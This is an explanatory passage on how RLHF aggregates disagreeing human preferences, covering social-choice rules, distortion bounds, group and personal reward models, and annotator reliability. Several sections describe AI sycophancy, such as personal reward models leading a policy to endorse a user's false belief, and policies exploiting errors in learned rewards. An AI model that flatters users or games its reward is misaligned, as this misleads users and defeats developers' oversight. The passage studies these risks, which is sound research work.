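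Fitting the reward model to the majority's choice on each pair restores majority consistency. However, Ge and colleagues prove that, with linear rewards, any rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality. They construct another rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, and at each position it chooses the response that beats the most others by majority vote. It considers only responses that a linear reward could rank there and that no unanimous preference rules out.

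These proofs show that failures can happen but not how often they do. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. Developers also usually train the features along with the final layer, although Halpern and colleagues cite later work extending the unanimity failure to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data, but it leaves non-linear reward models to future work.

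The comparison with elections is also imperfect because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of responses, many of them closely related. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the model itself changes as developers collect data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies responses that have distances between them, and notes that most work on alignment and social choice treats responses as unrelated.

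### How much average satisfaction training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons at least leads to high average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and one of 2 means that some population could get only half the average value that was possible.

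Gölz and colleagues assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number s multiplies the difference in value. s measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and is unrelated to the optimisation strength λ. If someone would choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, s is ln 99, or about 4.6. They also assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately, so their analysis leaves out all errors of generalisation.

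With one comparison per person and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For s = 4.6 this is 2.34. To see where the loss comes from, suppose just over 10% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.05. The first group chooses A almost every time, but the second chooses nearly at random because its preference is so weak. Every comparison comes out 50–50, so the data give no reason to favour A, even though its average value is 0.10 compared with 0.045 for the others.

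The next table compares the guarantees at s = 4.6. Nash learning works directly with the chance that one response beats another, without fitting a score.

| Method | No limit on KL distance | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF or DPO | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with s |

A distortion of 5.5 would mean that people get as little as 18% of the value they could have had. RLHF can do much worse with a KL limit, and its distortion has no upper bound if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

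The exponential result depends on an unusual set-up. Most comparisons involve a popular response that the base policy almost never gives, so the KL limit prevents the trained policy from choosing it. The policy has to choose between two other responses, whose scores depend mainly on how they did against the popular one. The response with the higher score can be exponentially worse on average.

Developers who draw their comparisons from the base policy avoid that mismatch. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad RLHF can be in that case, and call it a pressing open question. All these figures are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about the loss in a typical dataset. They are probably more useful as a warning about comparisons collected from other models, whose responses might be very unlike anything the policy can produce.

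### In defence of averaging

A company that deploys one model for everybody needs a rule for settling disagreements, and every rule has awkward cases. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Any such rule that respects unanimous preferences must either let one person dictate the result or sometimes let a third option change the order of two others. The effect of removing C is therefore not unique to Borda count.

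B may also be the better choice for a shared model. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. If each person values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, B's average value is 1.4 and A's is 1.2. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over intense or narrow support. That seems a sensible aim for most everyday requests, though they report the long-standing objection that Borda count can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

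Average satisfaction is easiest to defend when different people lose on different prompts, because most people then gain overall, and harder to defend when the same people lose every time. Saakyan and colleagues' finding that demographic background explains little of how severely raters judge in general is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that a religious minority loses on every prompt about religion. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

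But this is a defence of choosing a rule, and developers who fit a standard reward model usually haven't chosen one. They use a convenient loss function and get a rule close to Borda count, whose results depend on which responses they happened to sample. To maximise average satisfaction, a developer would need evidence of how strongly people feel, such as ratings. Halpern and colleagues also cite research showing that two comparisons from each person can, under certain assumptions, reveal much more than one about how preferences vary across a population.

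### Majority votes before training

Some developers settle disagreements earlier, by replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so what looks like routine data cleaning reverses the result and makes A the winner.

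It also discards the size of the majority, so a 55–45 split and a unanimous choice become the same label.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied this loss in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts they disagreed on, 42.6% had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the workers agreed that these posts were harmful but not on how to classify them. The workers also marked the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs of workers who labelled these posts differently, the marked words overlapped by more than half, so many of them were probably judging the same words by different standards.

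The researchers then trained three classifiers from BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on the proportions of each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make its prediction.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, divided posts | Confidence when wrong about hate or offence |
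|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Each annotator's own | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the damage is in the labels and that better training methods can't repair it. The accuracy figures are poor evidence for this. Accuracy here seems to mean agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that had learned the minority's view would count as wrong. Divided posts are also harder to predict by any method. The confidence figures are more informative, because a classifier trained on majority labels seems to be more certain than it should be about posts that divide people. With three annotators per post, one careless worker can create a 2–1 split. The study didn't test reward models, and the researchers offer the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

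Chua and colleagues let 20 Malaysian participants accept any number of responses. They use the term "preference-validity compression" for what is lost when only the most accepted response is kept. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. A single target would include only one of these dates.

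They labelled the three responses to each of the 107 prompts A, B and C, and counted how often each position came first:

| Position | Prompts where it came first | Prompts where most raters accepted it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

Position A seems to dominate if we count only winners, although participants accepted B slightly more often. Much of A's lead may be an artefact of how the researchers broke ties, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner. If they gave ties to the earlier letter, A would gain the most and C nothing. That would also illustrate their point that an arbitrary rule can create a clear winner where people see little difference.

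Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model scores responses rather than keeping only the winner, so one trained on all their participants' judgements could give two almost equally acceptable responses almost equal scores. Only strong optimisation would then suppress one of them.

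## Methods that keep disagreement instead of averaging it

Developers who don't want to average disagreement away have to decide what a model should do with it instead. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three possible aims:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
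- Steerable pluralism: the model can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

If someone asks whether the voting age should be 16, in a country where 60% of people think it shouldn't, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out the main positions. A steerable model argues for either side on request. A distributional model answers "no" 60% of the time, which is useful for simulating a survey but odd for someone who wants advice.

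For each aim, someone has to make a choice that the comparisons can't settle: which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population to match. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window produces false balance, that steering towards a broad group can stereotype its members, and that matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions too. A later survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), adds that developers should state whether the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup define success.

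For the first aim, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. This aim fits Chua and colleagues' finding that people often accept more than one answer to the same question.

Most methods below change the reward instead of the form of the answer. They still train the model to increase a learned score, so over-optimisation remains possible.

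### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores for each response. A wide distribution means that the response's value depends on who judges it or which criterion they use. The method uses ordinary comparisons, with no record of who made them.

In one version the distribution is a bell curve, and the model outputs its mean m and standard deviation s. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then:

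P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A second version assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

Suppose response A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while B has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. B has the higher mean, and about 62% of judgements would favour it. A cautious developer could instead compare the first percentiles, which lie 2.33 standard deviations below the means. These are 0.8 for A and −1.0 for B, so the developer would choose A.

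Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether this kind of caution reduces harmful outputs. They used HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Which criterion applied was usually clear from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. They then trained reward models on the mixture and used them to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

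| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

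The benefit came from judging each response cautiously, by the first percentile of its predicted scores instead of the mean. When responses were compared by mean score, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. With the first percentile, the ten-score version preferred it in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, and lost only two points of accuracy. The bell-curve version preferred it in 38 pairs, and that improvement over the standard model could be chance.

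This tested only the reward models, since the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores. The disagreement was also between two sets of instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a disagreement between people's values. Conflicting values, carelessness and missing information can all widen a distribution, and the method can't distinguish between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues group all three under "hidden context".

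The method may be most useful as a diagnostic. The response itself explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the bell-curve model trained on helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the one trained on harmlessness labels. It explained only 0.53 for the model trained on the mixture, which suggests that those labels combined different standards.

Caution can also hurt a minority. In the Pell Grant example, including the information has the higher average value. But most users lose a point from seeing it, so its first percentile is −1, compared with 0 for leaving it out. A cautious model would leave it out, because the rule depends only on the people who like an answer least.

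Using the first percentile should stop a policy from exploiting answers that do very well by one criterion and badly by another. But the model also predicts the spread, and the first percentile multiplies any error in that prediction by 2.33. A policy searching for high scores would tend to find responses whose spread the model underestimates. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributions don't represent uncertainty from limited data, so an unfamiliar answer could get a narrow spread because annotators never had the chance to disagree about it. The spread will also be narrow for padded answers if nearly everyone likes them.

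### Raising the worst-off group

Another approach gives each group of annotators its own reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, then train one policy to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

maximise (lowest average reward of any group) − (1/λ) × KL distance

The developers need to know which comparisons came from the same person, but they don't need to know the groups in advance. They start with several reward models and assign each annotator to the one that makes that annotator's choices most probable. They then refit each model on its annotators' comparisons and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the policy, they check which group currently has the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

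Suppose 80% of people like detail and 20% like brevity, with these rewards:

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Brief | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2 |

Without a KL penalty, maximising the average reward gives everyone the detailed answer, and maximising the lowest reward gives everyone the medium one. Switching from the detailed answer to the medium one lowers the average reward by 1.2 points and raises the minority's reward from 1 point to 7. Maximising the lowest reward would still select the medium answer if the minority were 1% of people, because the objective does not depend on group size. A small group of careless or malicious annotators would therefore have just as much influence.

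Bradley–Terry rewards also have no natural zero. If nine points were added to all of the minority's rewards, the detailed answer would score 10 for both groups, and the rule would choose it. Developers therefore have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before they can identify the worst-off group, and comparisons alone can't supply that scale.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. Simulated annotators preferred positive reviews in 80% of the data and short ones in the rest. Training with a single reward model produced positive reviews without regard to length. The max-min version produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two groups' preferences are compatible.

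Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 play 60 annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large and 42% when it was ten times as large. The next table shows how often the trained policies beat the original model by the second group's standards, for three pairs of preferences:

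| Pair of preferences | One reward, groups 10:1 | One reward, equal groups | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin seems to have trained on equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin leads there by two to eight points, but with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. Much of its improvement over the 10:1 column could come just from balancing the data.

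Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same principle to DPO. Their objective uses each group's DPO loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices:

minimise (highest DPO loss of any group)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and increases it fastest where the loss is highest, so later updates focus more on groups the policy serves badly. It also puts the group's name in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently instead of having to find a compromise like the medium answer.

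Ramesh and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Using IPO in place of DPO, they improved accuracy and reduced the loss for the worst-served country. But they marked each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random alternative as rejected, so the experiment preserved disagreement between countries but not within them.

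Losses are easier to compare across groups than rewards, but a high loss doesn't always mean a group is badly served. Suppose members of one group choose the answer they like better 95% of the time, and members of another do so only 70% of the time. Even a model that predicted these rates perfectly would have an average loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.61 on the second. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the second group even after there was nothing left to learn from it. Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and that it offers little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They suggest a compromise between the average and the worst case, but leave tuning it to future work.

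Neither experiment measures true quality as optimisation increases. Raising the lowest of several rewards makes it harder to exploit an error in only one of them. But MaxMin-RLHF optimises for whichever group's reward is lowest, and a minority's reward model has usually been trained on the fewest comparisons. If that model overrates some odd kind of answer, the policy can satisfy the objective by producing such answers. The minority's proxy reward then rises while its members get worse answers.

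### Inferring each person's reward

People in the same group still disagree, so *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a reward for each person. An encoder network uses a few of a person's comparisons to summarise their tastes as a list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores a response using both the text and z. The encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in z, and the curve is wide when the comparisons reveal little.

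Training maximises the probability of the person's other choices, minus a penalty when the distribution of z is far from a standard starting distribution. The developers need several comparisons from each annotator, but no demographic details. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates z from the answers, and the system uses the matching reward.

For their main language-model tests, Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each user cared about one quality. This table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choice:

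| Test | Standard | Distributional | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two users, Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The distributional model does no better than the standard one, because knowing that people disagree isn't enough to predict what any particular person wants. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a single ranking could hardly beat guessing. In ordinary data, where people agree about most bad answers, the advantage over a single ranking would be smaller. The advantage also shrank when there were four types of user.

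The researchers trained policies only in simulated robot tasks, where personal rewards led to more successful behaviour than a single reward. Choosing the questions that would reveal most about z halved the number needed to reach the same performance. The learned rewards varied widely in scale between values of z, so the researchers replaced each raw reward with the response's average chance of beating other responses, according to that person's predicted choices. This score always lies between 0 and 1, which also rules out the extreme errors that can defeat a KL penalty.

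The encoder can still infer the wrong preferences from a person's few answers. Suppose there are two types of user with opposite tastes, and each answer matches the user's type 75% of the time. The majority of answers then points to the wrong type 16% of the time with three answers and 7% of the time with seven. Even if the reward model describes both types perfectly, training or selection would then push the responses a misclassified user receives towards the opposite of their tastes, whereas a pooled reward would have been neutral between the two types.

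Data from real people suggest smaller gains than the simulations do. In PRISM-X, learning individual preferences raised ratings by only about a third as much as training on pooled preferences had.

### Steering a policy with anonymous data

Many datasets don't record which comparisons came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a method for this case and test it on simulated driving and robot control. It works as follows:

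1. An encoder turns each recorded piece of behaviour into a list of numbers, without using any preferences.
2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the loser's numbers from the winner's.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary, picks out a few directions from these differences. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, since one user may want what another dislikes.
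4. A new user answers some comparisons. Each direction gets a weight proportional to the typical probability (the geometric mean) it gave to the user's answers.
5. The weighted directions define a reward, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for that user.

The crowd's preferences may matter less here than the description suggests. Swapping the winner and loser of a comparison only reverses the sign of their difference. When users disagree enough that the differences average to about zero, reversing signs hardly changes the principal components. The components then depend mainly on which behaviours the researchers compared, and most of the information about preferences comes from the new user's own answers.

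In the hardest tests, a robot in a simulated kitchen had to do the one task its user wanted, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. Kalra and colleagues also tried a version that was given the annotator's identity for each comparison. Accuracy here means how well a method predicts the user's choices on new comparisons.

| Possible tasks | Known annotators: accuracy | Task success | Anonymous: accuracy | Task success |
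|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 83% | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% | 83% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 5% |

With three tasks, the two versions were almost equally accurate, but one succeeded more than three times as often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this difference. As with ordinary reward models, accuracy on comparisons is a poor guide to what happens when a policy trains on the reward. Kalra and colleagues don't report how the inferred rewards changed during training, so the policies may have over-optimised them or failed to learn.

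The older variational method reached only 52% accuracy and 10% success in the same kitchen environment with four tasks. Kalra and colleagues attribute some of its failures to posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives nearly everyone the same z and the personal reward becomes an ordinary pooled one. These results are weak evidence about language models because they come from control tasks with clear goals and a different user for each goal. Training a separate large language model policy for every user would also be expensive.

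### What splitting the data costs

Group and personal reward models have fewer comparisons behind each reward. The scaling law proposed by Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of the cost. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The table applies this to 300,000 comparisons divided equally between groups, with natural logarithms:

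| Groups | Comparisons per group | √(log M) | Loss in attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 3.55 | – |
| 2 | 150,000 | 3.45 | 3% |
| 10 | 30,000 | 3.21 | 10% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 2.83 | 20% |

Ten groups would lose only about 10% each, because the last 270,000 comparisons add so little. But this calculation makes several simplifications:

- The groups are the same size and equally easy to learn.
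- Each group's reward model learns nothing from the other groups.
- The law holds for each group separately, with the same constant in front.
- Developers stop optimising at exactly the right point.
- Every comparison is relevant to every prompt.

The second assumption makes the loss from splitting the data look too high, since methods such as variational preference learning train one network on everyone's comparisons. The last assumption makes it look too low. Aouad and colleagues' full bound replaces log M with log(1 + 2pM), where p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is one in a thousand, splitting the data among ten groups lowers the bound by 20%. When groups are unequal, the smallest lose the most. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons (3,000) loses 20% even under the simple rule, while a group that supplies 90% loses less than 1%.

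Splitting annotators into groups gives each group a reward aimed at what its own members want. If responses' values follow a bell curve, selecting by a pooled reward gives a group r times the gain it would get from its own reward, where r is the correlation between the two rewards. If splitting loses about 10% of the gain from a group's own reward, it is still better than pooling when r is below about 0.9. With ten equal groups, this means the rewards of any two groups have a correlation below about 0.8, or below 0.6 if the loss is 20%. Groups that differ only slightly would do better to share a reward model. It would make sense to separate people on the questions that divide them and pool their comparisons on everything else.

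Splitting the data also changes when to stop optimising. Under the same law, a policy trained for one of ten groups should stop about 2.3 nats earlier, or use about a tenth as many samples in best-of-n. If a developer splits the pool but keeps the old stopping point, every group's policy will be over-optimised.

### Whether a personal reward favours agreement

A personal reward model may also learn to agree with its user. Suppose half the annotators in a pool hold a false belief and choose the answer that endorses it 70% of the time, while the other half choose the correction 70% of the time. The pooled labels split evenly, so the reward gap is zero. A reward model fitted to one believer would score the endorsement 0.85 points higher. At λ = 4, a policy that initially gave both answers equally often would endorse the false belief 97% of the time.

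Personalisation is meant to fit answers to a user's taste, but comparisons alone don't show whether the user likes an answer because it suits their taste or because it confirms a mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggested having separate people write the prompts and judge the answers. Personalisation removes that safeguard, because the labels come from the person whose belief is at stake.

No study seems to have directly tested whether personal reward models learn more sycophancy than pooled ones, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for validating answers when the user seemed less open to disagreement. If those users judge answers in the same way, their personal reward models would learn a larger bias than a pooled model would. But in PRISM-X, the personalised model was about as sycophantic as the one trained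 on pooled ratings, so learning individual preferences didn't appear to add much sycophancy.

There is more evidence on giving a model information about its user without changing the reward. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles to more agreement, though user context didn't increase it in GPT 5.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing an earlier conversation before the question raised inappropriate agreement even when the conversation came from a different persona, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. The models may have been responding to the conversation's social tone as well as to what it revealed about the user.

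## What annotators are asked for, and whether their answers are stable

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to live on water alone for a week, and it explains how. A developer asks 100 annotators whether the answer is harmful, and 60 say yes. The other 40 may have misread the company's policy, not know the medical risks, or believe that adults should be free to take them. A more varied pool would probably misread the policy more often. It might add knowledge of the medical risks, and it is essential for learning how people's values differ. A developer therefore has to decide what the answers are for before widening the pool.

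### Three roles for an annotator

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under the evidence model, annotators help designers learn something, such as a fact or a community's views. Under the authority model, annotators help decide how the system should behave as representatives of the public, so designers have a reason to comply even when they think the decision is mistaken.

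Applied to the fasting answer, Coyne's recommendations look roughly like this:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | Quality check | What to do with a 60–40 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this break company policy? | Agreement with the designers' labels or with other annotators | Treat it as error and use one label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this dangerous? | Agreement with other annotators | Usually take the majority's answer |
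| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would the community find this unacceptable? | Neither kind of agreement | Record the 60% |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this answer? | Neither kind of agreement | Use a fair rule, perhaps majority vote |

Agreement between annotators is a sensible test when there is one right answer, such as a company policy or a medical fact, but the wrong one when the aim is to learn or represent people's views. If a population splits 60–40 on a question, two members picked at random agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), however careful they are. A developer who kept replacing annotators until agreement reached 90% would end up with a pool split about 95–5.

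The need for diversity also depends on the annotators' role. Designers who want annotators to copy their judgement have little use for it. When annotators supply facts about harm, the pool needs people who would notice different harms, but it need not match their proportions in the population. Proportions do matter for estimating a community's views, and they matter even more under the authority model, because annotators' only claim to decide anything is that they represent everyone else.

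Developers rarely say which role they intend annotators to play. OpenAI's InstructGPT team was unusually clear that it was "aligning to our preferences", which fits the way it screened its contractors. Anthropic let the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, so Coyne counts that project under the evidence model. But Anthropic also discussed hard cases with the workers in a chat channel, which would have mixed the researchers' judgement with the workers' own.

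Vague instructions leave annotators to choose their own role. The InstructGPT instructions, for example, did not say by whose standard an answer should count as helpful or harmless. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a comparison gives people no way to separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. Someone might want the fasting instructions for themselves but not want a chatbot to give them to teenagers. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why annotators so often disagree. This is a conjecture, since Coyne analyses published methods and doesn't test whether clearer instructions raise agreement.

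Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality. Designers could extend their own taste in style, consult experts about drug doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative group decide when a model should refuse political questions. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne replies that any single reward already weights these qualities, usually implicitly, and that designers can ask which of the three roles should settle the weighting.

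### Whether annotators have a view to give

Even a clear question can get a meaningless answer. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Some people answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot, and the wording can change it. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate.

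Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in preference data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching, a treasure-hunting game, once at 89 and once at 15. Another scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

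The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference formed on the spot. In one of those 14, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and then at 54. They attributed four other cases to confusion about the task and the last one to a real but unsettled opinion.

The explanations for these measured scores are interpretations. A swing from 89 to 15 could come from a slip of the mouse. A score may also depend partly on which other models' answers appeared alongside the one being scored. The coding scheme made some of the results almost inevitable, because the researchers inferred "no real preference" if they couldn't think of a reason to have one. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting that way.

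It is also hard to say how common the problem is. PRISM contains 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated very similar material, and in 20% of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in about half of these inconsistent pairs the responses were not identical, so some of the differences may be justified. The 44 identical cases can't be used to estimate a rate either, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

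PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, provides a cleaner test. It included three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and 100 annotators gave 281 pairs of ratings. Of these, 71% differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm in one wording and 0 in the other. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority were not, and the set of prompts was very small.

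The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency, but they leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. Part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

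Answers given without a real preference do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 80% of people with a view prefer one response, but 30% of all labels are coin flips. The observed share falls to 71%, which shrinks the reward gap by about a third, but the preferred response still gets the higher reward. The damage is greater if people without a view rely on a cue such as length. Suppose people with a view split evenly, while the 30% without one choose the longer answer four times in five. The longer answer then wins 59% of comparisons, and optimisation would amplify this bias towards length, as it does with sycophancy.

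Repeating questions would catch random choices but miss annotators who always pick the longer answer or consistently use their own definition of "helpful". Still, a person with unusual values can pass this test but might fail a check of agreement with other annotators, so repetition is better suited to a pool meant to represent a range of views. Removing everyone who fails could still make the pool less representative, although Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

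They recommend including a small set of repeated or reworded items in preference datasets. This seems especially worthwhile before fitting personal reward models, which may be trained on only a few answers from each person.

### Annotators under strain

Working conditions might also change people's answers in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation.

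Suppose 20% of comparisons come from annotators under strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating answer. A pair that would otherwise split evenly then splits 53–47 in favour of the validating answer, a reward gap of 0.12. A policy that started at 50% would give the validating answer 62% of the time at λ = 4 and 77% at λ = 10. As with other shared biases, hiring more people to work under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If the pool had 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, it would also provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

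These figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk took no measurements of annotators, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive posts. They propose a hypothesis with five predictions and a plan for an audit. One prediction is that annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual annotators could check this. Other predictions concern the trained models, which should be unusually validating towards distressed users but not when answering neutral questions.

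The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 prompts. It is meant to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that strained annotators caused any difference, particularly because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for some of Tulu 3's training data.

If the effect is real, recruiting annotators in many countries won't prevent it when they all work for the same contractor under the same quotas. A more direct test would be to draw comparisons at random from the same set and give them to annotators at the start and end of their shifts.

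### Asking the public for principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked people for general principles instead of judgements on single responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used the answers in training, building on Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback based on written principles.

The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults chosen to match the national population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They could add a statement after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or too unclear to use, which left 275.

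Polis divided the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

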